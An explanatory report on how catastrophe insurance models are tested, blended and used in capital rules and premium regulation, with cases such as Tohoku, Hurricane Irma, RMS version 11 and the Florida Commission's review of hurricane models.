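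Modelers can run a fairer test later, using the corrected measurements. But Guy Carpenter notes that where there were no instruments, modelers infer the hazard partly from the damage. Testing a damage curve against winds inferred this way is partly circular.

### Tohoku, Christchurch and Thailand

Three disasters around 2011 exposed more serious problems than a loss outside the estimated range. The March 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, had a magnitude of 9 and cost insurers about $35 billion. Guy Carpenter gives it as an example of a hazard more extreme than modelers had allowed for. Japanese seismologists had divided the offshore fault into segments and expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8 at most. Instead, many segments ruptured together and released about 32 times the energy of a magnitude 8 earthquake. The mistake was in the event set, and simulating more years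 can't correct it, because a model capped at magnitude 8 never generates a magnitude 9 earthquake.

The worst of the Christchurch earthquakes, in February 2011, had a magnitude of just over 6, which is not unusual for New Zealand. Modelers had underestimated liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet, sandy ground behave like a liquid. Houses tilted and sank, and the government later cleared whole suburbs. Better estimates of how often earthquakes occur would not have corrected this error, because it concerned how the ground responds to shaking.

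The main modeling firms sold no model for the floods that covered industrial estates north of Bangkok in late 2011. The floods caused about $45 billion in insured and uninsured damage. They also closed factories that supplied car and computer makers abroad, some of which had insurance against interrupted supplies. An insurer could still have used a map and its contracts, without any probabilities, to add up its loss if every property it insured on the flood plain flooded.

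According to Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), the company's models now cover the kinds of events and places responsible for 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025. This figure includes losses wherever a model exists, regardless of its accuracy, so Japanese earthquakes would have counted as covered in 2011.

### Growth in claims after the event

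Insured losses from Hurricane Irma, which crossed Florida in September 2017, now stand at about $33 billion, including the Caribbean. A month after the storm, when insurers had only begun to count their losses, Florida's insurance department had recorded $4.6 billion. Carrier Management (2017) compared this figure and a low early PCS count with AIR's estimate of $25–35 billion for American losses, and concluded that 25 years of modeling had not made hurricane estimates more accurate. In *After the storms*, Lloyd's described Irma as one of the better understood types of hurricane, but cited an insured loss of $35–55 billion, which is above the present total.

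Florida law gave people reasons to keep filing claims. Homeowners had three years to report damage from Irma, and an insurer that lost in court had to pay the homeowner's legal fees. Lawyers and contractors could therefore profit from finding new claims long after the storm. Many late claims were honest, because a leak can take months to show. Others were for ordinary wear, which an adjuster may be unable to tell from storm damage after two years. Industry totals do not separate lawsuits, fraud and honest late claims, so it is hard to say how much each added to Irma's cost. When Ian hit five years later, KCC still expected a high proportion of claims to end in litigation, according to *KCC Projects Hurricane Ian Losses Will Top $60 Billion* (Sams, 2022).

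Repair costs also rise while claims remain open. Verisk reports that labor shortages and rebuilding delays have added 20% to 30% or more to losses after large catastrophes. Its current model adds 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100-year American hurricane, but only about 2% to average losses from winter storms. Modelers can estimate this effect from past rebuilding, but litigation is harder to model because a legislature can change the rules between storms.

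Claims grow outside Florida too. Schneidmiller (2025) reports that estimates for hailstorms in northern Italy rose from $2.2 billion to nearly $6 billion, which industry sources blamed on outdated property values and inflation, among other causes. RMS (2009) found that PCS's first loss estimate was usually within 20% of its final one, with Ike and Wilma as exceptions. RMS suggested that Ike's moderate winds had caused damage around Houston that owners were slow to discover.

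Reported losses sometimes remain below the model estimate even after they grow. PCS first estimated the loss from Hurricane Milton at $5 billion and had raised that to $17.2 billion by January 2025, according to *PCS Milton loss estimate rises 15% to $17.2bn* (Singh, 2025). That was still less than half the midpoint of Verisk's estimated range.

### Hail, tornadoes and wildfires

Severe thunderstorms, with their hail, tornadoes and straight-line winds, have cost insurers more this century than hurricanes and other tropical cyclones, according to Aon's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century* (2026). Rosanes reports in *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal* that they cost $61 billion worldwide in 2025. Verisk attributes 40% of its global average annual loss to severe thunderstorms and 27% to tropical cyclones.

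These losses come from many moderate events. At Verisk's average of $771 million per event, $61 billion implies about 80 events in a year, so modelers can check their estimates far more often than for hurricanes. KCC has produced daily maps of hail and tornado winds since 2018, and its clients can compare the estimated losses with their claims weeks or months later. Clark nevertheless says in Insurance Journal's *The Care and Feeding of Property-Catastrophe Models* (2023) that frequent perils are much harder to model than hurricanes.

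Hail is hard to model partly because hailstorms are small and the historical records are inconsistent. KCC argues that fitting curves to these records works poorly and that modelers should simulate the atmosphere with physical equations instead. Mixides (2026) reports in *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight* that KCC is also training machine-learning systems on tens of thousands of labeled radar images. KCC sells these models, and Rosanes notes that KCC's paper does not establish whether the new methods improve loss estimates.

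Better weather simulation would address only part of the growth in losses. Rosanes cites research by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that attributes 80% to 90% of the long-term rise in American thunderstorm losses to economic and social causes, such as construction costs and litigation. He also describes a Moody's study that added details such as roof condition to the data on a sample of properties. The average modeled loss fell only slightly, but the modeled loss for nearly half of the properties changed by more than 15%. An insurer that looked only at its total modeled loss would have missed most of those errors in individual prices.

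Clark told Naik that insurers will not sell flood cover without a good model to price it. When insurers sell few policies, they also have few claims they can use to improve a model.

Two Los Angeles fires in January 2025 cost insurers about $41 billion. Verisk reports that they "fell within the modeled range," but its catalog contains 100,000 simulated years, so a loss could fall within that range even if the model's estimate of its probability was badly wrong. A better test would use the return period the model assigned to a loss of this size before the fires, but Verisk's report does not include it. Wildfire accounts for 6% of Verisk's current global average annual loss, or about $10 billion, and the two fires cost about four times that.

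### Yearly totals and Verisk's $171 billion

A yearly loss total tests both a model's event rates and its losses per event, but each year provides only one total. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) compares simulated losses from German windstorms with insured losses from 1999 to 2020, adjusted to 2020 property values. No storm reached the reporting threshold of €200 million in ten of those 22 years, and the other 12 years had 20 storms in total. A 22-year record has about a 20% chance of including at least one 1-in-100-year loss.

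Verisk's modeled global average annual loss for 2026 is $171 billion, while Verisk (2026) cites industry estimates of $107 billion to $129 billion for actual insured losses in 2025. The $107 billion estimate is 37% below the modeled average. That gap is consistent with the average, because a few extremely expensive years raise the average above the loss in a typical year. Verisk puts the 1-in-100-year total at $477 billion, and its *Modeling insured catastrophe losses* says that most years should fall below the average. But insured losses in 2024 were $145 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), well above the $120 billion average that Verisk published that year.

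After adjusting past losses for inflation and growth in property, Verisk finds that they averaged $134 billion a year from 2016 to 2025, which is $37 billion below its modeled average. A skewed curve fitted to Verisk's published results has a standard deviation of roughly $80 billion, so the standard error of a ten-year average is about $25 billion. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that the modeled average is too high. Part of the gap is deliberate, because Verisk assumes that warmer seas have raised today's hurricane risk above the historical level.

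Verisk's estimate of average losses has nearly doubled since 2021, when it was $87 billion. Growth in insured property of 7% a year would have raised it to about $122 billion by 2026. The rest of the increase comes from changes that include new models and revised allowances for repair costs. These may all be improvements, but because modelers revise their figures every year, no version is used long enough to build up a record against actual losses.

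### What a fair test of a 1-in-100-year loss would require

To test an estimate of the 1-in-100-year loss, the modeler would have to fix it before the year began and state which losses it included. Once the claims had settled, which would take several years, someone independent would have to adjust the total for any change in the insured property. Testing one region this way would take far too long, because even if the estimate is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that no loss reaches it in a century.

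A useful test would need about 1,000 independent annual results. If a model's 1-in-100-year loss is correct, about 10 of those results should reach it. If the true chance is 2% a year, about 20 should. A tester who rejected the model when 16 or more results reached that loss would wrongly reject a correct model about 5% of the time and catch one that understated the chance by half about 84% of the time.

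Fifty regions followed for 20 years would provide 1,000 results. The regions would have to be far enough apart that one storm could not affect several of them, so Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes could both count, but neighboring Gulf states could not count separately. The test would also measure the accuracy of the firm's estimates only as a group, so estimates that were too high in Japan could offset estimates that were too low in Florida.

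Little of the evidence needed to compare model estimates with losses is public. In *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm tried to compare seven flood models with claims because few such comparisons existed. They later reported errors in their own data and methods, and the journal is reviewing a major correction.

The size of a past loss is not enough to determine its return period. The rating agency S&P estimated that the three main hurricanes of 2017 together caused about a 1-in-40-year loss. Reinsurers gave widely different return periods for the same season, and S&P concluded that differences in what they insured could not fully explain the variation, according to Intelligent Insurer's *2017 cat losses revealed surprising differences in reinsurers’ exposures*.

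Testing 1-in-10-year figures would produce results ten times faster than testing 1-in-100-year figures, and a model that failed would deserve little trust at longer return periods. Passing would be weaker evidence of reliability at those periods, because a Japanese earthquake model could have matched the recorded frequency of magnitude 7 earthquakes and still left out the possibility of a magnitude 9 like the one in 2011.

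## Combining models that disagree and stating the uncertainty

Insurers may need centuries of loss data to learn which model estimates the 1-in-100-year loss correctly, so they have to choose among several plausible estimates or combine them. These estimates can differ widely even when every modeling firm starts from the same list of buildings. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014) compares results that four firms submitted to the Florida Commission for one statewide portfolio of homes.

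| Firm | 1-in-100-year loss | Firm's own 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | $47.5 billion | $25.8–74.5 billion |
| AIR | $50.6 billion | $48.4–52.7 billion |
| EQECAT | $56.3 billion | $17.9–103.2 billion |
| Applied Research Associates | $62.1 billion | $43.0–145.7 billion |

The highest estimate is 31% above the lowest, and AIR's interval is so narrow that it excludes the other three firms' estimates. The average annual losses differ more, from $3.5 billion for RMS to $5.3 billion for Applied Research Associates. When the firms ran only historical storms through their models, the averages still ranged from $2.7 billion to $4.1 billion, so most of the disagreement probably came from the winds and the damage curves, not from the rates of simulated storms.

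Newer models disagree about as much. In *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026), the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, a state-created insurer, gives four models' results for the property it covers on the Texas coast. With long-term hurricane rates, the average annual loss ranges from $296 million (Cotality, formerly CoreLogic) to $465 million (Verisk). A year earlier, Verisk's figure was 7% above RMS's. After both firms updated their models, the gap grew to 24%.

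### RMS version 11

One firm's estimates can also change sharply between versions of its model. When RMS released version 11 of its American hurricane model in 2011, insurers' modeled losses typically rose by 20% to 100%, and some estimates for Texas doubled, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). Florida's expected losses rose by only 6.5% statewide, RMS officials told Insurance Journal (2011), but the changes varied widely within the state. Estimates fell in parts of Miami-Dade County, while many companies that specialized in inland homes saw increases of 50% to 70%, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves Use of Revised RMS Hurricane Model* (2011).

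Kistler (2011) gives RMS's reasons in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*. The firm had recalculated how quickly hurricanes weaken over land. Detailed measurements covered only about 20 years, so RMS simulated roughly 40 times as many storms as the record contained. It also used satellite images to improve its estimates of how forests and buildings slow the wind. The old surge model had used only a storm's features at landfall and therefore missed surges like Katrina's, so RMS replaced it with one that followed each storm across the ocean.

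RMS had also collected more than $2 billion in claims from Hurricane Ike. In those claims, roofs had failed at lower wind speeds than engineering principles and building codes predicted. This was good evidence about moderate winds around Houston, where much of the loss occurred at 60 to 90 miles an hour, but weaker evidence about other regions or more violent storms.

AIR also made large changes. Its version 12 changed the modeled average annual losses of one broker's clients by between −21% and +62%, according to Guy Carpenter's *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011). An insurer also cannot rely on the average change a modeler announces. Guy Carpenter (2024) found that under a later RMS version, insurers' modeled losses tended to rise by more than RMS had indicated. RMS had assumed that the country's buildings were becoming newer and stronger, but the buildings in most insurers' portfolios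 were no newer than before.

RMS version 11 affected reinsurance prices in January 2012 less than many had expected, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012). Even so, an insurer that relied on RMS alone might have seen its estimated losses double without selling any new policies. If it had instead averaged RMS equally with an unchanged model that originally gave the same estimate, its estimate would have risen by 50%.

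### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

Suppose an insurer trusts two models equally, and they give these yearly chances of exceeding three losses.

| Loss | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| $20 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| $30 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |

Severity blending averages the models' losses at the same return period. If the 1-in-100-year loss is $10 billion in model A and $30 billion in model B, the blended loss is $20 billion.

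Frequency blending averages the probabilities at the same loss, as in the last column. The 1-in-100-year loss is where the averaged probability falls to 1%, somewhere between $20 billion and $30 billion. Linear interpolation puts it at

$20 billion + $10 billion × (1.1 − 1.0) / (1.1 − 0.55) = $21.8 billion

Calder, Couper and Lo (2013), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, point out that frequency blending follows from treating the weights as degrees of belief. If an insurer gives model A a probability *w* of being right and model B a probability 1 − *w*, the rules of probability require that

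P(loss ≥ *x*) = *w* × P(loss ≥ *x* in model A) + (1 − *w*) × P(loss ≥ *x* in model B)

With equal weights, the chance of a $20 billion loss is 1.1%, or one in 91. An insurer that believes this contradicts itself if it calls $20 billion its 1-in-100-year loss. Calder and colleagues justify severity blending on the grounds that a figure halfway between two good models' estimates is unlikely to be badly wrong.

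Frequency blending can give the higher or the lower figure. Here, the probability at $20 billion is 0.2% in model A and 2% in model B. The average is 1.1%, so frequency blending puts the 1-in-100-year loss above $20 billion. If model B's probability had been below 1.8%, frequency blending would have given less than $20 billion. In an example from the Casualty Actuarial Society, the two methods differ by only 1% at a return period of 100 years, but frequency blending gives a loss 4% lower at 1,000 years and 10% higher at 10,000 years. Both give almost the same average annual loss, so the choice of method affects capital and reinsurance more than the basic premium.

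Insurers can blend models by frequency by mixing their simulated years. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) describes a 70/30 blend that randomly takes 7,000 of one model's 10,000 years and 3,000 of the other's. Each year keeps its events, so the insurer can still apply its reinsurance contracts to them, whereas a severity-blended curve has no underlying events. But mixing years makes it hard to give one model more weight in Florida and another more weight in Georgia, because a single storm can hit both states.

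### What an average hides

In the example, the insurer might buy enough reinsurance to cover losses up to $21.8 billion, believing that larger losses have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance is about 1 in 550 if model A is right and 1 in 55 if model B is right. The insurer would have reported the same $21.8 billion if both models had agreed on it.

Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, show how this can affect prices. They ran 15 models of hurricane activity through the same simplified RMS loss model for about five million Florida homes. They set the premium at the expected loss plus 10% of the capital needed to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Individual models gave premiums from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion. The frequency blend gave a lower premium than 12 of the 15 models, even though surveys find that insurers usually charge more when unsure of the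 probabilities.

As an alternative, they set capital using a weighted average of the highest and lowest 1-in-200-year losses. The weight on the highest loss reflects how much the insurer dislikes uncertainty, not how likely it thinks each model is to be right. Equal weights gave a premium of $11.3 billion, and putting all the weight on the highest loss gave $13.6 billion.

This makes the insurer's caution visible, but the capital depends entirely on the two most extreme models. When Dietz and Niehörster removed the most pessimistic one, the equally weighted premium fell to $10.1 billion. An insurer using this method would need a good reason for including each extreme model. Dietz and Niehörster also acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of the weight insurers use in practice.

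### Choosing the weights

Latchman (2014) of AIR describes blending weights as expressing relative confidence in each model, and warns that adding a poor model to a good one can worsen the result. Insurers can judge the models by reviewing their science and comparing their results with past claims, but past claims don't rank the models reliably. RMS's total for Florida hurricanes from 1992 to 2005 was about 3% below the adjusted industry losses, but its estimates for individual storms ranged from 73% too low for Ivan to 33% too high for Frances and Jeanne combined. Andrew alone made up half the total, so a model could score well mainly by fitting that one storm.

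Nielsen's *Uncertainty in Hurricane Frequency* (2013) explains that RMS weights its own hurricane frequency models by their past skill. However, Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) called the best way to weight whole catastrophe models "still unresolved."

Some public insurers weight models by the rank of their loss estimates, which avoids judging the models themselves. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) orders six models from the lowest expected loss to the highest and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. This limits the influence of an outlier but assumes the true value is near the middle. The fund designed the weights for the range of losses it covers and warns that they can distort estimates above that range. A Florida Senate bill, *SB 1448* (2026), would have the fund average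 all the models the state accepts.

In Texas, a committee recommended weights of 20% each for the models with the highest and lowest loss estimates and 30% each for the middle two, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025). These weights give a 1-in-50-year loss of $3.74 billion before claims-handling costs when applied to the four models' long-term results, while a plain average gives $3.78 billion. The individual models' estimates range from $3.24 billion to $4.65 billion, so the choice of models matters far more than the choice between these two sets of weights.

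### Shared data and shared errors

Averaging reduces error most when the models make independent mistakes. If *n* models each have an error with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *c*, the error of their average has standard deviation

*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only 21%, and averaging any number of models with that correlation cannot reduce it by more than 29%.

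Catastrophe models are far from independent. They use the same hurricane record and many of the same scientific papers, and Emanuel and Elsner advised both RMS and AIR on hurricane rates after 2005. Guy Carpenter therefore warns against using the differences between models to measure the total uncertainty. It still recommends using several models, because firms have different claims data and make different choices about damage curves and formulas. Combining models can partly cancel errors from these sources, but not errors from the short hurricane record they all share.

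PropertyCasualty360's *Mapping the Landscape* (2012) points out that no blend of models would have included the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, because the scientific consensus had ruled it out. The article also cites a British insurers' guide that warned a simple blend could give "a false sense of security." A modeler might have guarded against this omission by giving some weight to a minority view, even if the developers of every commercial model had rejected it.

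### Logic trees and uncertainty bands

A logic tree lets one model include minority views. At each point where experts disagree, the modeler lists the alternatives and gives each a weight. Experts might disagree about how often a fault ruptures or, in an example from Verisk's *Understanding Uncertainty*, about which equation to use for the strength of the shaking. Each path through the tree is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it.

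Suppose experts give 60% weight to a fault rupturing once in 100 years and 40% to it rupturing once in 250 years. They also give 30% weight to an equation under which half of all ruptures cost at least $10 billion, and 70% to one under which a fifth do.

| Rupture rate | Share costing at least $10 billion | Weight of path | Yearly chance of such a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 18% | 0.50% |
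| 1 in 100 | 20% | 42% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 250 | 50% | 12% | 0.20% |
| 1 in 250 | 20% | 28% | 0.08% |

The weighted average of the four paths, a frequency blend, is 0.22% a year. Reporting only this average would hide the disagreement again, while reporting the paths as well shows that the return period could be anywhere from 200 to 1,250 years. Repeating the calculation at every loss level produces a band around the exceedance curve, which a modeler with hundreds of paths might draw to contain 90% of the total weight. The band covers only the alternatives included in the tree.

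In 1999, David Miller of Guy Carpenter measured how much of the uncertainty in hurricane models comes from the short record alone. He used the parametric bootstrap, which generates many artificial records from a fitted model, refits the model to each one, and compares the results. For high return periods, the 90% band ran from 50% to 250% of the estimated loss, according to Guy Carpenter (2011).

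A second Guy Carpenter study that year also accounted for errors from wrong formulas, omitted causes of loss and numerical approximation. It put the true 1-in-100-year loss of a nationwide portfolio between 50% and 230% of the model's figure, with only 68% confidence. The estimates of these additional errors depended partly on the researchers' assumptions, whereas Miller calculated his band from the size of the record.

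In 2011, Guy Carpenter narrowed the national band to 60% to 190% of the modeled loss to reflect improvements in modeling. The band for a local portfolio was 25% to 430%, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011). At those limits, if the modeled local loss is $1 billion, the actual loss could be $250 million or $4.3 billion. Local bands are wider because fewer hurricanes have struck any one area. Guy Carpenter also compared the intervals that the three main modeling firms had reported for Florida's catastrophe fund and judged them all too narrow. AIR's interval of 4% either side of its Florida estimate must leave out most of the uncertainty that Miller measured.

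### Adjusting a single model

Some insurers prefer to use one model, study it closely and correct the parts they think are wrong. One reason is cost, since most companies license only one, according to Reinsurance News. Another is that insurers can trace an odd result to a particular damage curve or storm rate much more easily in a single model than in a blend. Calder and colleagues favor blending where several models have merit, but they agree that an insurer should use one model alone if it is clearly the best.

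The Casualty Actuarial Society's presentation works through an adjustment of this kind for an insurer that likes a hurricane model but thinks its near-term rates are too high. The model has 1.76 landfalls a year at its long-term rates and 2.20 at its near-term rates, an increase of 25%. The insurer believes 13% is more reasonable. Because 13 is 52% of 25, it moves each event's rate 52% of the way from the long-term value to the near-term one. Raising every long-term rate by 13% would lose the model's information about which storms and coasts the near-term forecast affects most.

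Each adjustment needs evidence, but the insurer's own claims may come from only one or two storms. An insurer with only one model also has no warning of a mistake that rival firms have avoided. A reasonable compromise is to run the business on one adjusted model, check it against others, and investigate large differences before deciding whether to average the results.

### Clark's characteristic events

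Karen Clark argues in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that running several models is still one approach, because they all estimate losses in essentially the same way. She proposes instead that the insurer take a hurricane of 1-in-100-year strength for the region, called a characteristic event, and calculate the loss it would cause at different landfall points along the coast.

In Clark's Texas example, the main models agreed on a 1-in-100-year industry loss of about $40 billion. The characteristic hurricane would cause fairly small losses along most of the coast, but more than $50 billion anywhere near Galveston or Houston and more than $150 billion at the worst landfall points. An insurer could therefore stay within its limit for a 1-in-100-year loss while holding far too many policies around Houston.

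The $40 billion and $150 billion figures are consistent. A storm of that strength has a 1% yearly chance of striking somewhere in the region, but a much smaller chance of coming ashore at the worst place. If it were equally likely to hit any of ten stretches of coast, its yearly chance of hitting the worst one would be about 1 in 1,000. Characteristic events are a good way to find dangerous concentrations, but an insurer still needs event rates to set a premium. The strength chosen for a 1-in-100-year storm also depends on the same short hurricane record. Clark sells this method, but insurers can check the concentrations it reveals against their own list of policies.

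### Buying the model with the lowest losses

Insurers have a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate, because it lets them charge less or sell more policies with the same capital. In 2026, an unnamed modeler told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business," according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*. This is one account from someone on the side that sells the models, and it doesn't show how common the practice is.

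The practice, often called model shopping, would lead to underestimates even if every modeler were honest. Suppose four models are right on average and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the four will typically be about 21% too low. For the Texas portfolio, the lowest average annual loss is 19% below the mean of the four models. Modelers who know that clients shop this way also have a reason not to raise their estimates.

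RMS raised its estimates anyway in 2011. It said it had to use new information whether that increased or decreased the estimated risk, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Why RMS Revised Its Hurricane Model* (2011). Insurers have some reason not to shop for a low estimate, because reinsurers choose their own models when setting prices. Florida insurers were already paying reinsurance prices based on version 11 of the RMS model before the state let them use it to justify their own rates. Regulators can refuse to approve the worst models, but insurers still have several to choose from.

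An insurer that blends models can still shop for the result it wants if it picks the weights after seeing the results. The Texas committee recommended its models and weights on October 23, 2025, more than five weeks before the date of the property data used in the final model runs. Its members could still have guessed from the previous year's results which models would produce high results.

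## How model results entered capital rules, credit ratings and premium regulation

An insurer has to report its estimated 1-in-100-year loss, whether it comes from one model or several, to rating agencies and regulators, who use modeled losses to decide how much capital the insurer needs. Some states also decide which models it may use to justify its premiums. An estimate that could take centuries to test can therefore determine whether an insurer keeps its rating or gets a rate increase.

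### Capital tests

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely an insurer is to pay its claims, and many lenders and brokers avoid insurers with poor ratings. For years, A.M. Best subtracted a modeled catastrophe loss from an insurer's capital and checked whether the remaining capital was enough for its other risks. The modeled loss was the larger of the losses from a 1-in-100-year windstorm and a 1-in-250-year earthquake, after reinsurance. After the 2005 hurricanes, A.M. Best added a second severe storm to the test, and the disputed $82 billion claim was based on this version. Fulcher and colleagues report that rating agencies also began demanding detailed access to insurers' model results and wanted to judge the quality of the modeling.

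Since October 2017, A.M. Best has used this score:

Score = 100 × (available capital − required capital) / available capital

AM Best calculates required capital at four confidence levels. The strictest, 99.6%, uses the 1-in-250-year catastrophe loss, and an insurer that scores above 25 at that level earns the top assessment. S&P long based its catastrophe charge on the 1-in-250-year total of catastrophe losses over a whole year. Under its 2023 criteria, it tests capital at four confidence levels, from 99.5% to 99.99%.

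British regulators were using a 1-in-200-year standard by 2006, and Fulcher and colleagues say it significantly increased actuaries' use of catastrophe models. The European Union wrote the same standard into Article 101 of its Solvency II directive, adopted in 2009 and applied from January 2016. An insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%. The requirement covers all its risks together, including investments, but a 1-in-200-year storm can largely determine the capital required of a company that mainly insures coastal property.

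American state regulators coordinate their capital rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). They added a catastrophe charge to their formula for 2017, after several years of collecting the figures for information only. The charge is √(*H*² + *E*²), where *H* and *E* are the 1-in-100-year losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, both after reinsurance.

| Test | Figure taken from the model | Who chooses the model | Check |
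|---|---|---|---|
| A.M. Best | Losses at several return periods, up to 250 years | The insurer | Analysts review the data and results |
| S&P | Yearly total at long return periods | The insurer | Analysts review the insurer's modeling |
| NAIC charge | 1-in-100-year hurricane and earthquake losses | The insurer, from an approved list, or its own model with permission | The insurer must use the same data and assumptions as in its own risk management |
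| Solvency II, standard formula | None directly; the insurer applies official factors to its insured values | Regulators, who set the factors | Supervisors check the calculation |
| Solvency II, internal model | The full range of losses, with capital set at 1 in 200 | The insurer | Supervisors approve the model in advance |

Under Article 126 of the Solvency II directive, an insurer that buys its model from an outside firm must meet the same requirements as one that builds its own. The insurer's managers must therefore be able to explain and defend a model whose code they may never have seen. Supervisors can check the data, the reasoning and the consistency of the results, but they cannot directly verify the 1-in-200-year loss.

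### An insurer whose modeled loss rises by 40%

Suppose an insurer of coastal homes has $400 million of capital. Its reinsurance pays up to $400 million of any hurricane loss above the first $100 million, and its other risks require $120 million of capital. Leaving out taxes and smaller items, both the NAIC and A.M. Best formulas then reduce to

Required capital = √(120² + hurricane loss after reinsurance²)

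A new version of the insurer's model raises every hurricane loss by 40%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year loss before reinsurance | $500 million | $700 million |
| 1-in-100-year loss after reinsurance | $100 million | $300 million |
| Capital required by the NAIC formula | $156 million | $323 million |
| 1-in-250-year loss before reinsurance | $650 million | $910 million |
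| 1-in-250-year loss after reinsurance | $250 million | $510 million |
| A.M. Best score at 99.6% | 31 | −31 |

The modeled 1-in-100-year loss rises by 40%, but the insurer's share of it triples because the insurer had bought reinsurance to match the old figure. Regulators would not require the insurer to act, since its $400 million of capital still exceeds the $323 million threshold. Its rating agency score is the more urgent problem, having fallen from the top band to well below zero.

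The insurer could restore its old position by buying another $260 million of reinsurance. If reinsurers charged 5% of the cover, this would cost $13 million a year. It could instead raise about $356 million of capital. It could also cut all its business by 29%, or cut less by dropping the policies that add most to its largest losses. Reinsurance looks like the cheapest remedy for the first year, but the price may not stay at 5% if other insurers use the same model and all need more cover at the same time.

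### The Florida Commission

Capital rules concern whether an insurer can pay claims. Florida also wanted to control how models affect homeowners' premiums. In 1995 its legislature created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to settle disputes among actuaries about the new models. The Commission adopted its first standards in June 1996 and accepted AIR's model that year.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has 12 seats, for state officials, actuaries and academics. Five were vacant at the time of its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), including those reserved for a meteorologist, a statistician and a computer scientist. The Commission's Professional Team, made up of outside reviewers with expertise in all three fields, does most of the detailed checking at the modelers' offices.

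The standards fall into six groups. General standards cover the qualifications of a modeler's staff and, in the 2025 edition, its use of AI. Meteorological standards cover storm rates and winds, statistical standards cover how well the model fits past data, and vulnerability standards cover damage to buildings and their contents. The other two groups cover insurance calculations and software. A model must meet every standard that applies to it. The Commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year, and it accepted six models under the 2023 edition, from Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, KCC, Impact Forecasting and a state-funded university project.

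The legislature asked the Commission to determine whether models were "accurate or reliable" but did not define the words. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results on repeated use, without known bias. The first definition is circular, but it is hard to see what else the Commission could have used, because nobody can observe a true 1-in-100-year loss.

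The Commission's decisions bind insurers more tightly than they did in 2006. Under the law the Florida Senate published that year, insurers "may" use the Commission's standards in rate filings. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), they "must", and they may not adjust an accepted model's results in a filing. An insurer that believes a model underestimates storm surge therefore cannot correct the results in its filing. It can still choose among the accepted models, which leaves some room for model shopping.

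Modelers would not reveal their methods at public meetings because their competitors could attend or read the transcript. The Professional Team therefore examines confidential material at the modeler's office. A 2005 law also lets Commission members discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, although the Commission must vote in public. Since 2010 members have had to record the closed meetings, but the recordings are not public. A homeowner can learn that the Commission accepted a model, and can read much of the modeler's submission, but cannot see everything used to calculate the premium.

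The university project gives the state its own model. The legislature required insurers to supply claims and property data for it, and let regulators use it when reviewing premiums. Florida had spent nearly $2.7 million on it by 2007. An RMS executive said that year that it produced higher loss estimates than any other model, which would support higher premiums for homeowners.

### Why RMS withdrew its five-year model

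RMS was the first modeler to ask the Commission to accept a five-year rate. The Professional Team concluded that the model failed several standards. In Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007), Commission member Howard Eagelfeld listed the team's concerns, including how RMS chose its meteorologists, some of the questions it asked them, and its use of years with warm seas. The team could not verify that the expert elicitation was an acceptable technique.

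RMS withdrew its model in May 2007 rather than request a second visit or argue its case before the full Commission. The Commission therefore never voted on the model, though some reports say it was rejected. The Commission had just accepted hurricane models from AIR and EQECAT, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fla OKs EQECAT AIR Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007). PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) reported that RMS resubmitted its model with the plain average of landfalls since 1900 and won approval in June.

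Eagelfeld said that no rule automatically excluded a five-year forecast, but in practice one was hard to get approved because the standards required rates based on the record since 1900. Robert Hartwig, chief economist at the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, blamed politics and accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". Only Georgia had also rejected the forecasts, and consumer groups thought the other states had been too lenient. The quiet seasons that followed made Florida's decision look wise, but the reviewers had objected to how RMS produced the forecast, and that objection did not depend on how the seasons turned out.

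### California's wildfire models

California long required insurers to base the wildfire part of a premium on past losses, averaged over at least 20 years. Insurers complained that this did not account for the growing danger, and several stopped selling new policies. In December 2024 the state began to let them use wildfire models. Every other state already allowed this, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025).

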